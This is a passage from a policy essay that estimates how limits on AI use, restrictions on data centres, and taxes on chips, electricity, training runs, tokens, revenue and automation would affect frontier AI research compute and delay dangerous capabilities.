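Suppose a developer uses 40 units of compute for research and 60 for customers, and a broad rule halves customer use. If the freed 30 units move to research, research compute immediately rises by 75%, from 40 to 70. Under Greenblatt's equation, methods would then improve about 29% faster. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, by Peter Barnett (2025; not the forecaster Matthew Barnett), catalogued 36 improvements in the training of two models and found that the compute used to develop the more demanding ones doubled every year. A 75% increase would cover about ten months of that growth.

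The loss of revenue takes longer to matter. If revenue pays for 60% of next year's chip purchases and falls by half, those purchases fall by 30%. Suppose that without the rule the developer would have bought 300 units and grown from 100 to 400, a fourfold increase like the yearly growth in Anthropic's compute spending, with 160 units going to research. Under the rule, it buys 210 units and has 310 in total. Customers use 120, half of what they would have used. That leaves 190 for research after a year, 19% more than without the rule.

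The table repeats the calculation for developers that rely to different degrees on revenue from customers. It assumes that investors do not make up the lost revenue.

| Share of purchases that revenue pays for | Change in research compute at once | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | +75% | +47% | +40% |
| 60% | +75% | +19% | +5% |
| 90% | +75% | −9% | −30% |

In the long run, research loses compute if revenue funds a larger share of compute purchases than the share of compute that customers use. Both shares are 60% in the middle row, so research's gain shrinks towards zero but never becomes a loss.

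Anthropic's customers, including people who use Claude for free, used at most 34% of its compute in the first half of 2026. If customer revenue pays for 65% of its future compute purchases, halving customer use would raise research compute by 26% at once, as the freed chips moved to research, but lower it by 11% after a year and eventually by 23%. These shares vary widely between companies. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer Z.ai spent $183 million on research compute and $9 million on inference in six months of 2025, and had revenue of $27 million. A limit on use would free almost none of its chips and reduce its funding only slightly.

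The resulting delay is small. If halving all customer use lowered research compute by 23% from the start, the formula for a single cut would give a delay of about five weeks at the old pace of progress. If the shortage of chips also slowed the search for better methods, the delay would be nearly three months for a thousandfold gain. No legislature has come close to halving customer use. If a rule like the therapy bans removed 1% of a developer's revenue, the same formula would give a delay of less than a day.

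A broad limit on use gives research more chips immediately but fewer later, so it could bring forward a dangerous capability that was less than a year away. It is more likely to delay one that is several years away, provided that investors do not replace the lost revenue. Anthropic has $132 billion in hand and could replace the revenue for some time.

### What developers do with their own systems

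A ban on selling a system does not stop its developer from using it. Anthropic's self-reported figures on internal use show how much a developer might do without customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day that quarter as in 2024. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of AI research that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, and about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Anthropic added that Claude did not yet work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

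A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considers the fraction of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because AI changes what work a company does. If engineers ask Claude for thousands of tests that nobody would have written by hand, Claude writes a larger share of the code but saves them little time.

The sales that Anthropic gives up are more informative. Since April 2026, its monthly internal use of Claude, valued at customer prices, has exceeded its monthly payroll (excluding shares given to staff). Anthropic could have sold some of that compute to waiting customers, so it must expect to gain a lot from using Claude itself. This comparison overstates the cost of internal use, because Anthropic's prices are several times what it spends on serving customers. Under a ban on sales, using Claude for research would cost Anthropic even less, because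 it would lose no sales by doing so.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable successors. A developer with that plan would probably give most of its freed chips to capabilities research. Mint reports that about 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. At that rate, fewer than two of the 30 freed units in the example would go to safety work.

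A developer without customers would lose some useful feedback, such as reports of tasks its model fails at. It could recover part of this by having its own staff and agents use the model more. A legislature could extend a limit on use to research inside AI companies, but no state limit passed so far does this.

### Restrictions on buildings and power

Limits on data centres and electricity reduce total compute, so they don't free chips for training as limits on use can. Voters who approved local limits on data centres and officials who paused power approvals in Texas did not need to mention training to affect it. Anthropic warns investors about delays in connecting data centres to the grid, legal challenges and equipment shortages, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

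The blogger felipecalerof objects in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that a moratorium on data centres restricts deployment as much as training. It also holds back less capable AI and specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. This is a real drawback, but unlike a moratorium, a rule that exempted chips used for customer service would need some way to stop developers from moving them to research.

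Leading developers could escape much of the effect for a few years by outbidding other buyers of compute. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. If restrictions made the world's supply 20% smaller than it would have been, a developer that had expected to use 12% of it could get as much compute as planned by taking 15%, leaving less for hospitals, universities and smaller firms. Once the leading developers used most of the supply, they could no longer grow this way, and a limit on construction would slow them directly.

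A developer can also protect research by cutting the compute that serves customers. If the developer in the example lost 20 units to a power shortage, it could take all 20 from customers and keep 40 for research, but it would lose about a third of its revenue. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides compute between research and customers. It buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a moratorium that blocks new projects today might not reduce its compute for a year or more.

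### Alliances between people with different worries

These effects bear on whether people worried about AI risk should join the artists campaigning against image generators. Matthew Barnett advised against it in his essay *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites* because he thought the campaign was a badly targeted way to delay AI. (The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s.)

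The artists' demand that developers ask or pay before training on their work is formally a limit on development, but it would do little to delay the most dangerous capabilities. A system can learn to find software flaws or carry out AI research without training on paintings. Requiring developers to pay for all text and code would affect such systems too, but Anthropic could afford licences that a small rival could not. Barnett's criticism therefore holds up well for the campaign he was discussing.

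The replies raised two difficulties for him. On c.trout's democratic view, people can have good reason to support the artists even if the rule delays nothing dangerous. Noosphere89's overhang argument counts against delay in general, including the kinds that people worried about catastrophe prefer. A limit on use would also create its own overhang, because the developer would keep improving its system while the law kept it out of offices. When the limit ended, employers would get several years of progress at once, and workers would have less time to adjust than if AI had arrived gradually.

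Felipecalerof proposes limits on research compute to deal with catastrophic risk, and a separate tax on deployment, rising with a system's capability, to slow the loss of jobs. A union and a group worried about catastrophe could campaign together for a bill containing both. But legislators might pass the part about jobs and drop the part about research. Similarly, California's governor rejected conditions on training and later accepted a law on disclosure. The group worried about catastrophe would then have used its influence to pass a rule that might leave researchers with more chips.

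People who object to data centres are more promising allies in this respect, since the rules they want would reduce compute for training as well as for customers. But many of them would be content with moving a data centre to another county or with lower electricity bills, neither of which would slow AI. An alliance that also included organised labour would be hard to maintain, because construction unions generally want the data centres built.

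A weak rule may still be worth accepting first. Felipecalerof notes that a mild slowdown might be easier to pass and could be tightened later if evidence of danger appeared. He also gives a counterargument, that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another tool would work better. Starting with a weak rule makes most sense when it gives officials something they would need for a stricter one, such as figures on each developer's research compute, and a ban on AI in one profession would not do that.

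### What the public would not learn

Limits on use also make it harder for people outside the laboratories to find out what AI can do. In *Updating my AI timelines*, for example, Barnett wrote that using language models, including ChatGPT, had helped persuade him that human-level reasoning was less of an obstacle than he had thought. He added in the comments that he had learned from ChatGPT how strong GPT-3, an earlier model, already was. He had tried GPT-3 before but had never been good at prompting it. Although Barnett forecast AI progress in detail, he underestimated an existing system until a company released a version that was easy to use. Legislators with less experience would be more likely to make the same mistake.

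The problem would be worse if developers kept their best systems to themselves. Anthropic acknowledges in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the public cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories, and proposes to publish regular figures and give outside evaluators access. METR's higher estimate of Anthropic's pace already depends partly on unreleased models. Evaluators can reduce the gap in public knowledge, but a small team cannot try as many tasks as millions of users do.

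Public experience with AI also helps a society prepare. Felipecalerof argues that people who can see which AI abilities are eliminating jobs can plan better for the next ones, and that the spread of less capable AI lets institutions find their own weaknesses before stronger systems arrive. Limits on use reduce this experience, so people who want delay to gain time to prepare lose part of its benefit.

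But wide access has its own dangers. Nolan reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its revenue this year came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. Keeping the most capable systems from general sale while letting vetted researchers test them would prevent some of that misuse and preserve some of the knowledge. The developer could still use those systems to build the next ones, however.

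## Choosing what to tax

Legislators who want to slow AI with a tax have to decide what to tax. A tax on chips makes both training models and running them for customers more expensive. A tax on the tokens that customers buy does not apply to training, and if it reduces sales, it could free chips for research, as a ban on some uses could. The choice also depends on whether officials can measure the tax base, who ultimately pays, and how companies would avoid the tax.

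*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments: ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers that automate, and five general reforms such as a wealth tax. None of the 34 directly taxes training runs or research compute. A tax on computer equipment or cloud computing would raise the cost of training, but also of every other use of the machines. Most of the politicians behind current proposals want money for workers or public services, and few mention the pace of AI research.

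### Matching the tax to its purpose

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harmful activity, to help the people it harms, and to pay for regulators. They argue that the purpose of a tax should determine what is taxed. If harm grows with use, they would tax use. If the harm comes from production, they would tax an earlier step, for example by taxing a company simply for training a large model.

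By this reasoning, someone worried about dangerous capabilities should tax compute or training. But Faivre and Cen suggest addressing the risks of large models, including catastrophic risks, with taxes on excess or windfall profits, meaning profits above some normal level. They consider size thresholds too easy to get around, and they acknowledge that a profit tax does not price any particular harm. A developer that keeps half of its windfall still has good reason to train the next model, so such a tax could fund regulators but would barely delay development.

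Taxes have a political advantage over most of the other measures. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax legislation with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, a procedure that avoids the 60 votes usually needed in the Senate. However, Senate rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another aim. A tax so high that it stopped an activity, and therefore raised almost nothing, might not qualify.

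### The stock of machines and the flow of their use

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood consider how governments could raise money if AI took over most paid work. They define transformative AI as machines that can do practically all valuable work, including physical work, which is a stricter test than Barnett's growth rate of 30%. Their advice depends on whether a tax falls on the stock of computing equipment or on the flow of services from it. A yearly charge on each chip in a data centre taxes the stock, so the owner owes it even if the chips are idle, while a token tax falls on the flow and is due only when someone uses the model.

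Economists usually prefer to tax what people finally consume. If a government taxes ovens, for example, bakers buy fewer of them and make bread in a slower, more expensive way. A tax on bread can raise the same money while bakers keep using the cheapest method. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that, under certain conditions, a government should avoid taxing the goods that businesses use to make other goods.

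Korinek and Lockwood describe a first stage in which AI does more and more of the work but people still consume most of what the economy produces. At this stage, they would rely on consumption taxes, including taxes on the tokens and robot services that people buy for themselves, and would exempt business purchases. A family would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but an accounting firm would pay none on the tokens it used to prepare accounts. Korinek and Lockwood would tax compute at this stage only as a fallback, for example if too many people evaded consumption taxes.

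In the second stage, AI systems absorb a growing share of resources for purposes that no human consumer benefits from, such as accumulating more equipment. A consumption tax would miss this activity, so Korinek and Lockwood would tax the capital that the systems control, including compute. They compare it to a growing tree, because a larger harvest gives people more now but leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the best rate is

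tax rate = 1 − β

where β is the weight people give to consumption next year relative to this year. If β is 0.96, the government should take 4% of the capital each year. The answer changes if people are less willing to postpone consumption. In one of their examples, with capital that earns 20% a year, the best rate is about 11%.

Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes as a source of revenue and leave aside those meant to steer behaviour or correct for harm, including the risk of human extinction. They object to a compute tax in the first stage because it discourages investment in AI, which is the effect that supporters of delay want. Their own proposals would do little to delay the training of more capable models or the replacement of office workers, because they would exempt AI development from compute taxes and businesses from token taxes.

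Their argument still helps in judging the economic loss from delay. A compute tax that slows AI also makes the economy less productive than it would have been, and a government that wants the delay should count that loss even if the tax raises a lot of money.

### Chips and data centres

Officials could collect a tax on AI chips from a handful of manufacturers or from the owners of large data centres, and check tax returns against shipping records. A tax on purchases would raise the value of chips that companies already own, which would give established developers an advantage over newcomers. A yearly tax on ownership would cover both old and new chips.

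Officials would also have to choose a unit to tax. If they taxed each chip, manufacturers would make fewer, larger chips. British carmakers responded in a similar way in the 1920s, when Britain taxed cars on a horsepower figure calculated partly from cylinder width. They built engines with narrow cylinders and long strokes, which reduced the tax for the same real power. A tax on the number of operations a chip can perform per second would be harder to avoid through design, though officials would need to update it as chips changed.

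Buyers might not bear the cost of a tax on chips. Suppose a chip costs $10,000 to make but sells for $40,000 because factories cannot make enough of them. If every country imposes a tax of $10,000 per chip, buyers will still pay $40,000, including the tax, for the same number of chips. The manufacturer receives $30,000, which is still far more than its costs, so it keeps making as many as it can. The tax raises a lot of money but does not delay AI until manufacturers respond to lower profits by building fewer factories. Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing such unusually high profits because doing so does not change what companies produce. A tax in only one country would work differently, because manufacturers could sell elsewhere.

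Faivre and Cen discuss a tax on computing time bought from data centres, which would cover both training and inference. Its main weakness is that a large company could avoid it by building its own data centre. The government could also tax a company's use of its own machines, but it would have to charge by the unit because internal use has no sale price.

Before adding a tax, governments could withdraw existing tax breaks. Ramzanali cites figures showing that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, though not all of it was for AI. One of the breaks, bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment in the year of purchase instead of over several years. A company that buys $1 billion of chips and pays tax at 21% saves $210 million immediately. If it had to spread the deduction evenly over five years, the savings would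 be worth about $181 million at an interest rate of 8%, so bonus depreciation is worth about $29 million, or 3% of the purchase price.

The break can be more generous if the company borrows, because it can also deduct its interest payments. Korinek and Lockwood note that this can make the tax rate on the investment negative, which amounts to a subsidy. According to Ramzanali, leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, so they benefit mainly if the cloud companies they rent from pass on the savings.

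Ending bonus depreciation would have a modest effect. If it raised the cost of all AI equipment by 3% and developers bought correspondingly less, the formula for a single cut gives a delay of about four days at the old pace of progress. But the change would stop the government from subsidising equipment that it might want to tax.

### Electricity

Electricity is easier to measure than almost anything else in AI, because utilities already meter it. Faivre and Cen note that a tax on data-centre electricity covers training, inference and a developer's internal use. The tax also falls on other computing, and they doubt that AI can be clearly separated from it. A search engine, for example, uses electricity to answer queries and also produces data that can later train a model.

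Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour on data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity. Thomson Reuters reports that she expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which could go towards public lands, affordable housing, hazardous waste sites and infrastructure. That sum implies consumption of 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which matches Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's estimate for all American data centres in 2023. Data centres have grown a good deal since then, so the tax would probably raise more than she expects.

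A tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity would barely slow AI. Suppose an AI chip, including its share of the cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts and rents for $2 an hour. The tax would add 1.5 cents an hour, or 0.75%. A developer with a fixed budget would buy about 0.75% less compute, and if every developer faced the same tax, progress would slow by about a day. Equipment accounts for most of the cost of AI compute, so even a tax that doubled the price of electricity would add only a few per cent to the cost of a training run.

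Senator Elizabeth Warren has also called for an AI tax, with particular attention to the energy that data centres use. Her stated aim is to pay for education, apprenticeships, guaranteed jobs and unemployment insurance, according to Common Dreams. Virginia's legislature has approved a tax tied directly to data-centre electricity use, apparently the first in the United States, according to Faivre and Cen.

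An electricity tax is a poor way to slow research, although it is a reasonable way to make data centres pay for the grid. Data centres could avoid a tax on grid electricity by generating their own, so a well-written tax would cover that too. They could also replace old chips with new ones that do more work for the same power. This would reduce the strain on the grid, as many supporters want, but it would leave the developer with more compute.

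### Large training runs and research compute

A tax on training runs would target capability development directly. A developer can calculate the number of operations in a run from the number of chips, their speed and the length of the run, and officials could check the figure against data-centre records. Customers would bear little of the tax at first, because the developer would pay it before the model went on sale.

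The tax would need a threshold. Faivre and Cen warn that a tax on all training would discourage small companies from adapting existing models. But a developer that owed a flat $50 million for any run above 10^26 operations would have a strong reason to stop just below that number. Taxing only the operations above the threshold would avoid this sudden jump in the tax owed. Developers could still divide the work into several smaller runs, or train one model and use its output to train another. The law could count all the compute behind a model, including the compute used for any models whose output it was trained on, but officials would then need to reconstruct each model's training history.

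Even if perfectly enforced, a tax on final training runs would miss most research. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than the final training runs of released models. The tax would encourage developers to spend more on experiments and find methods that need less training. Better methods already account for much of the growth in effective compute, so this could undo a good part of the delay.

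Research compute, which includes those experiments, is therefore a better tax base, but it is much harder to measure because developers switch chips between research and serving customers from hour to hour. If officials relied on a company's own classification of its compute, the company could describe its experiments as tests of a customer product.

One way to reduce this problem would be to tax all compute and refund the part that a developer can show it used for paying customers. The developer would have to prove that compute was for customers, rather than officials having to prove that it was for research. Officials could check sales against invoices and the customers' own records, whereas research leaves only internal records. If Anthropic had 100 units of compute, it would pay tax on all of them and could claim a refund on at most 34, based on its customers' share of use in early 2026.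 Inspectors would still need to look for sham sales to subsidiaries, and the government would have to decide whether free users counted as customers.

This is nearly the opposite of what Korinek and Lockwood recommend for raising revenue, which is to exempt AI development and tax final consumption. The tax would also create the records officials would need to cap research compute. It is weaker than a cap in one respect, because companies may treat it as a fee for permission to continue, as Faivre and Cen note. A developer that expects to earn hundreds of billions of dollars from a more capable model may be willing to pay a large fee.

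### Training data

Ramzanali's list includes taxes on data in general, on surveillance data and on data brokers. Model developers, online platforms and the brokers themselves would pay them. A tax on training data could compensate writers and artists, as Faivre and Cen suggest, but the details would affect who gained. If a rule were based on how much a developer pays creators, rather than on how many creators it pays, the developer could satisfy it by signing one large contract with a publisher.

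The amount of training data is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. Faivre and Cen report that GPT-3 was trained on about 240 billion tokens and the more recent Llama 3 on 15 trillion, so developers need far more data than they used to. But developers can reuse the same text, have existing models write new text, or train on mathematical and programming problems with answers that a computer can check. Reasoning models rely heavily on such problems, which developers can generate themselves. A data tax would therefore encourage the kind of training that has recently sped up progress.

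Officials would also struggle to check companies' tax returns. Developers rarely publish what they train on, and a website's records don't show whether its data was copied for training or simply read. The tax would fall more heavily on companies that openly license their training data than on those that conceal where it came from.

### Tokens

The most detailed proposal in Congress is a tax on tokens. Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced it as the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, H.R. 10044 (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 6 August 2026, and the House referred it to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Like the Sanders-Casar bill, it will lapse in January.

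The bill's main purpose is to pay for jobs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, explains that the revenue would fund a new Work Protection Administration, which would make grants to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the bill, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a covered company would owe either 2% of the market value of the tokens it processes or 3% of what it receives for AI services, whichever is larger. Both rates would rise once unemployment exceeds 5%, on a measure that includes people who have given up looking for work. The bill would exclude some research and nonprofit uses.

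Casar also wants to slow job losses, and in May he called in The American Prospect for an AI tax that would do this and fund a jobs programme. In an interview with the New York Times' DealBook newsletter, reprinted in MATR's *The bill to tax A.I. tokens* (2026), he responded to the objection that the tax would reduce the use of AI by saying that the country should remove incentives to automate jobs and give workers time. His is one of the few AI taxes in Congress whose sponsor openly defends it as a way to slow something, in this case the replacement of workers by AI.

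The tax would hardly do so at its starting rates. Suppose an employer can replace a clerk who costs $50,000 a year with AI services that cost $5,000. A 3% tax adds $150 to the cost of the AI, and the employer still saves almost $45,000. The tax could affect the choice where AI and a worker cost nearly the same, but the price of AI for a given task has tended to fall quickly, so few costs would stay that close for long.

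Tokens have no fixed size, so a company could reduce a flat charge per token by packing more text into each one. Casar told DealBook that this is why the bill uses the larger of token value and revenue. Taxing value also avoids favouring the most capable models. A flat charge of $1 per million tokens would triple the price of a simple model that costs 50 cents per million, but would add only 4% to the price of an advanced model that costs $25.

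Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to tax. Under the bill, a company that runs such a model pays the tax if it uses the model to reduce its workforce costs. Officials would have to establish why the company installed the model, and the company could plausibly claim it wanted to improve its service. Employers that now buy AI from OpenAI or Anthropic would have a reason to switch to models they run themselves. Faivre and Cen raise a similar concern that a tax on bought AI services would encourage companies to build their own.

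Faivre and Cen also object that a token tax mostly misses the earlier development that produces the models. Descriptions of the House bill differ on which tokens it would tax. Casar's office refers to tokens that companies sell, whereas PolicyRisk refers to tokens they process, which could include a developer's internal use. Even on the broader reading, internal use would often not increase the tax owed. The 2% charge on tokens exceeds the 3% charge on revenue only if the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times revenue. A developer could therefore use tokens worth up to half of its sales for its own research before its tax bill rose.

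The tax would also raise little if it counted training tokens. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At an assumed value of $1 per million, they would be worth $15 million, and the tax on them would be $300,000. Token counts are a poor measure of how much compute training uses, because a model ten times larger needs about ten times as much compute to train on the same text.

The tax could slow research slightly by taking money from developers. At its recent rate of revenue, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year if it paid the full 3% itself. That is 2% of the average yearly cost of its five largest compute contracts. If it and other developers cut their compute purchases by 2%, the delay would be about three days at the old pace. Anthropic might raise its prices instead, but customers already want more than it can supply. This suggests it could have charged more before the tax,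 so it may have to absorb part of the cost.

DealBook asked Casar about many economists' objection that a tax on a business input is less efficient than a higher tax on profits. He answered that use of AI would grow as it replaced workers, while a company's profits might have nothing to do with AI. His answer makes sense for a tax meant to pay for jobs, particularly while some of the leading developers make no profit. But token use also grows when AI helps employees do more without replacing them, so it tracks job losses only loosely. Korinek and Lockwood would exempt business use altogether, and so nearly all of the activity that worries Casar.

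In August 2026, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates suggested taxing AI tokens, according to MATR. So support for the idea extends beyond the left of the Democratic Party, although supporters may want quite different rates and exemptions.

### Revenue, profits and shares

A tax on AI revenue resembles a token tax but does not depend on how a company measures its product. *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026) cites an Axios report from March that Senator Brian Schatz had drafted a progressive excise on the revenue of AI companies, along with federal support for state and local governments to hire people who had lost their jobs. Such a tax would miss developers that sell nothing. Safe Superintelligence said when it was founded in 2024 that it would release no product before building superintelligence, so it could do years of research without paying the tax.

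Companies that sell many products could hide their AI revenue. Google, for example, can include AI in its search engine and earn money from the advertisements beside it. Faivre and Cen expect companies to label as much of their activity as possible as something other than AI, or to split into separate firms. As a partial remedy, they suggest taxing companies according to their own marketing, so that a firm that advertises an AI product pays the AI tax. A firm that dropped the label to avoid the tax would lose sales, at least while the label attracts customers.

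Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act would impose a 5% tax on digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI use and a 50% tax on excess profits, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. The proceeds would go into a fund for purposes such as retraining displaced workers. The advertising tax might cover some of the AI that Google and Meta provide for free. The profits tax would raise nothing from a developer that is currently making losses, and it would not discourage a developer from spending all its revenue on research, since that spending keeps its profits low.

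Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a tax that certain AI companies would pay in shares equal to 50% of their outstanding equity (Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*). A public fund would hold the shares and make yearly payments to Americans. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Congress) justifies the tax by describing AI as a public resource that gets its value from humanity's books, art, code and research.

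In theory, a one-time levy on existing shares changes nobody's behaviour, because the companies have already made the investments and cannot avoid the tax by investing less. Korinek and Lockwood find that an unexpected tax on existing capital does less damage than a continuing tax on its returns, but they consider it impractical because investors would fear that the government might do it again. That fear could slow capability development more than a small tax on tokens would, because leading developers rely heavily on investors to fund future compute. The levy is a poor tool for planning a delay, since its effect would depend on what investors believed. Public ownership also gives the government a reason to want AI companies to grow, because its fund would gain when they did.

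### Automation by employers

Employers in the United States pay payroll taxes on wages but not on software. An employer owes $3,825 a year in payroll tax for a clerk who earns $50,000, and no longer owes it after replacing the clerk with AI. A 2020 study by economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, cited by Ramzanali, estimated that American taxes on labour were above 25%, compared with about 5% on software and equipment. Ramzanali adds that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from labour, so large-scale automation would also reduce the money available to help displaced workers.

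His list contains four taxes on employers that automate: a robot tax, equal tax treatment of labour and capital, a tax on layoffs and a surcharge for displaced workers. All four affect when employers deploy AI, but not research. Equal treatment is the easiest to administer because it changes the rates on things the government already taxes. The others require officials to decide whether AI replaced a worker or helped the remaining workers do more, which Faivre and Cen regard as hard to measure.

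If employers had to pay tax on the automation layoffs that California now requires them to disclose, they would attribute more layoffs to weak sales or a reorganisation. They could also avoid the tax by not replacing employees who retired. Much of the harm would fall on young people looking for their first job, since hiring anyone would expose an employer to a possible future tax.

The best-known theoretical case for a robot tax supports only a temporary one. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), by the economists Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models an economy in which young people can choose between routine and non-routine occupations, but older routine workers can no longer switch. In this model, the government should tax robots while those older workers are still in the labour force, because having fewer robots raises their wages. Once they have retired, the best robot tax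 is zero.

This supports delaying deployment for as long as the present generation of workers needs, provided that the next generation can move into non-routine jobs. The model assumes that robots can do only routine tasks. If AI can do both kinds, young people have no safe occupation to choose, and the case for ending the tax when older workers retire is weaker. Korinek and Lockwood discuss related work in which Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz favour taxes that steer technology towards helping workers, but find that steering becomes ineffective once labour has lost most of its value. Both results suggest that an automation tax is most useful early on.

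There is little evidence from practice. South Korea reduced a tax credit for companies that invest in automation, which is often called the first robot tax although it places no charge on robots. Faivre and Cen cite a study suggesting that it could create jobs cost-effectively. Factory machines stay in one place and have a purchase price, so the result may not apply to software that an employer rents by the token.

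The strongest practical objection to an automation tax is the loss of productivity. In *The Case Against Taxing Robots* (2019), Robert Atkinson of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, argued that productivity growth is the main source of higher living standards and that earlier automation did not reduce the total number of jobs. He is right that the tax would reduce productivity, and a government that adopts one should admit it. His historical evidence is less reassuring about AI that can do most of the newly created jobs too. Even if total employment held up, a 58-year-old clerk who lost a job might not get one of the new ones, which is the situation Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles had in mind.

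### Which date each tax would move

If the aim is to delay dangerous capabilities, research compute is the best thing to tax, followed by chips. A chip tax is easier to collect, but ordinary users pay part of it, and it may have no effect while factory capacity limits the supply of chips. A tax on business use of AI is more precise if the aim is to protect jobs for some years. Taxing both research compute and business use would serve both aims, and would prevent spare chips from moving to research when the tax reduces business use.

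| Tax base | Can officials measure it? | How companies might avoid the tax | What it could delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | Only with access to developers' records | Describe research as customer service | Capabilities |
| Large training runs | Fairly well | Divide runs, or spend more on experiments | Capabilities, though less reliably |
| Chips | Yes | Redesign chips or buy them abroad | Capabilities and use |
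| Data-centre electricity | Yes | Generate power on site or install more efficient chips | Capabilities and use, both slightly |
| Training data | Poorly | Reuse data, generate it or conceal its source | Neither by much |
| Tokens sold | Yes, for sales | Run open-weight models or build AI in-house | Mainly use |
| AI revenue | Fairly well, except for mixed products | Include AI in other products | Mainly use |
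| Excess profits or shares | Profits with difficulty, shares more easily | Spend more on research, or move profits | Neither by much, unless investors withdraw |
| Automation by employers | Poorly | Leave vacancies unfilled or give other reasons for layoffs | Use in place of workers |

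## Setting the tax rate

Once legislators have chosen a tax base, they can calculate the rate from the delay they want or from the harm that developers impose on everyone else. The two methods may give very different rates.

### Starting from the delay

The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by one per cent. If it is the same at every price, a tax reduces purchases to the fraction

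f = (1 + t)^−e

of what they would have been, where t is the tax rate (1 for a tax of 100%) and e is the elasticity. Putting this fraction into the formula for a single cut gives

delay in years = e × ln(1 + t) / ln(G)

where G is the yearly growth of effective compute. At the old pace of progress, G is 15. With an elasticity of 1, a one-year delay then needs 1 + t to equal 15, which is a tax of 1,400%. A chip that now sells for $40,000 would cost $600,000. With an elasticity of 0.5, the tax has to be 22,400% and the same chip would cost $9 million.

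| Delay wanted | Tax if elasticity is 2 | Tax if elasticity is 1 | Tax if elasticity is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 12% | 25% | 57% |
| 3 months | 40% | 97% | 290% |
| 6 months | 97% | 290% | 1,400% |
| 12 months | 290% | 1,400% | 22,400% |

Legislators usually discuss far smaller taxes. A charge of 50 cents per million tokens, for example, is a 2.5% tax on a model that sells for $20 per million. Even if the whole charge fell on research compute, it would delay progress by about three days.

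A tax that slows growth has to keep rising. To hold physical compute growth to 2x a year instead of 5x, assuming an elasticity of 1, a government would need a tax of 150% in the first year, 525% in the second and about 1,460% in the third. If it announced this schedule in advance, developers would buy as many chips as they could before each increase. Taxing the chips companies own every year, or taxing research compute as they use it, would remove most of the reason to stockpile.

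These rates assume that methods keep improving at their usual speed no matter how few chips developers have. If progress in methods depends partly on research compute, as in Greenblatt's equation with its exponent of 0.45, a smaller tax is enough. The next table gives the rate that would delay a hundredfold gain in effective compute by one year if the tax covers experiments as well as training.

| Pace of progress before the tax | Dependence of methods on research compute | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 0.5 |
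|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | None | 290% | 1,400% | 22,400% |
| Old pace | Partial | 97% | 290% | 1,400% |
| Twice the old pace | None | 1,400% | 22,400% | About 5 million % |
| Twice the old pace | Partial | 130% | 440% | 2,800% |

Experiments need chips, so the rows with partial dependence are more plausible. In those rows, with an elasticity of 1, a one-year delay requires a tax of roughly 300% to 450%. That is very high, but many governments tax cigarettes at several times their pre-tax price.

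### How developers respond to the price

The elasticity accounts for most of the difference between the columns, and there are several reasons to expect a value near 1 for leading developers. A company with a fixed budget for compute buys half as much when the price doubles, which is an elasticity of exactly 1. A race between developers can also produce an elasticity of 1. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a contest in which each developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance of all systems. If performance grows with compute to the power β and two equal developers compete for a prize worth V, each spends βV/4 on compute, leaving safety aside. This amount does not depend on the price of compute, so a tax reduces how much compute they get but not how much they spend.

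A developer without rivals might respond more strongly. If the value of its research grew with compute to the power 0.45, and it bought compute until another chip was no longer worth the price, its elasticity of demand for compute would be 1 / (1 − 0.45), or about 1.8. (The 0.45 describes how the value of research changes with compute, not how purchases change with price.) The response would probably be weaker in the first year or two, because developers have signed long contracts that they cannot cancel.

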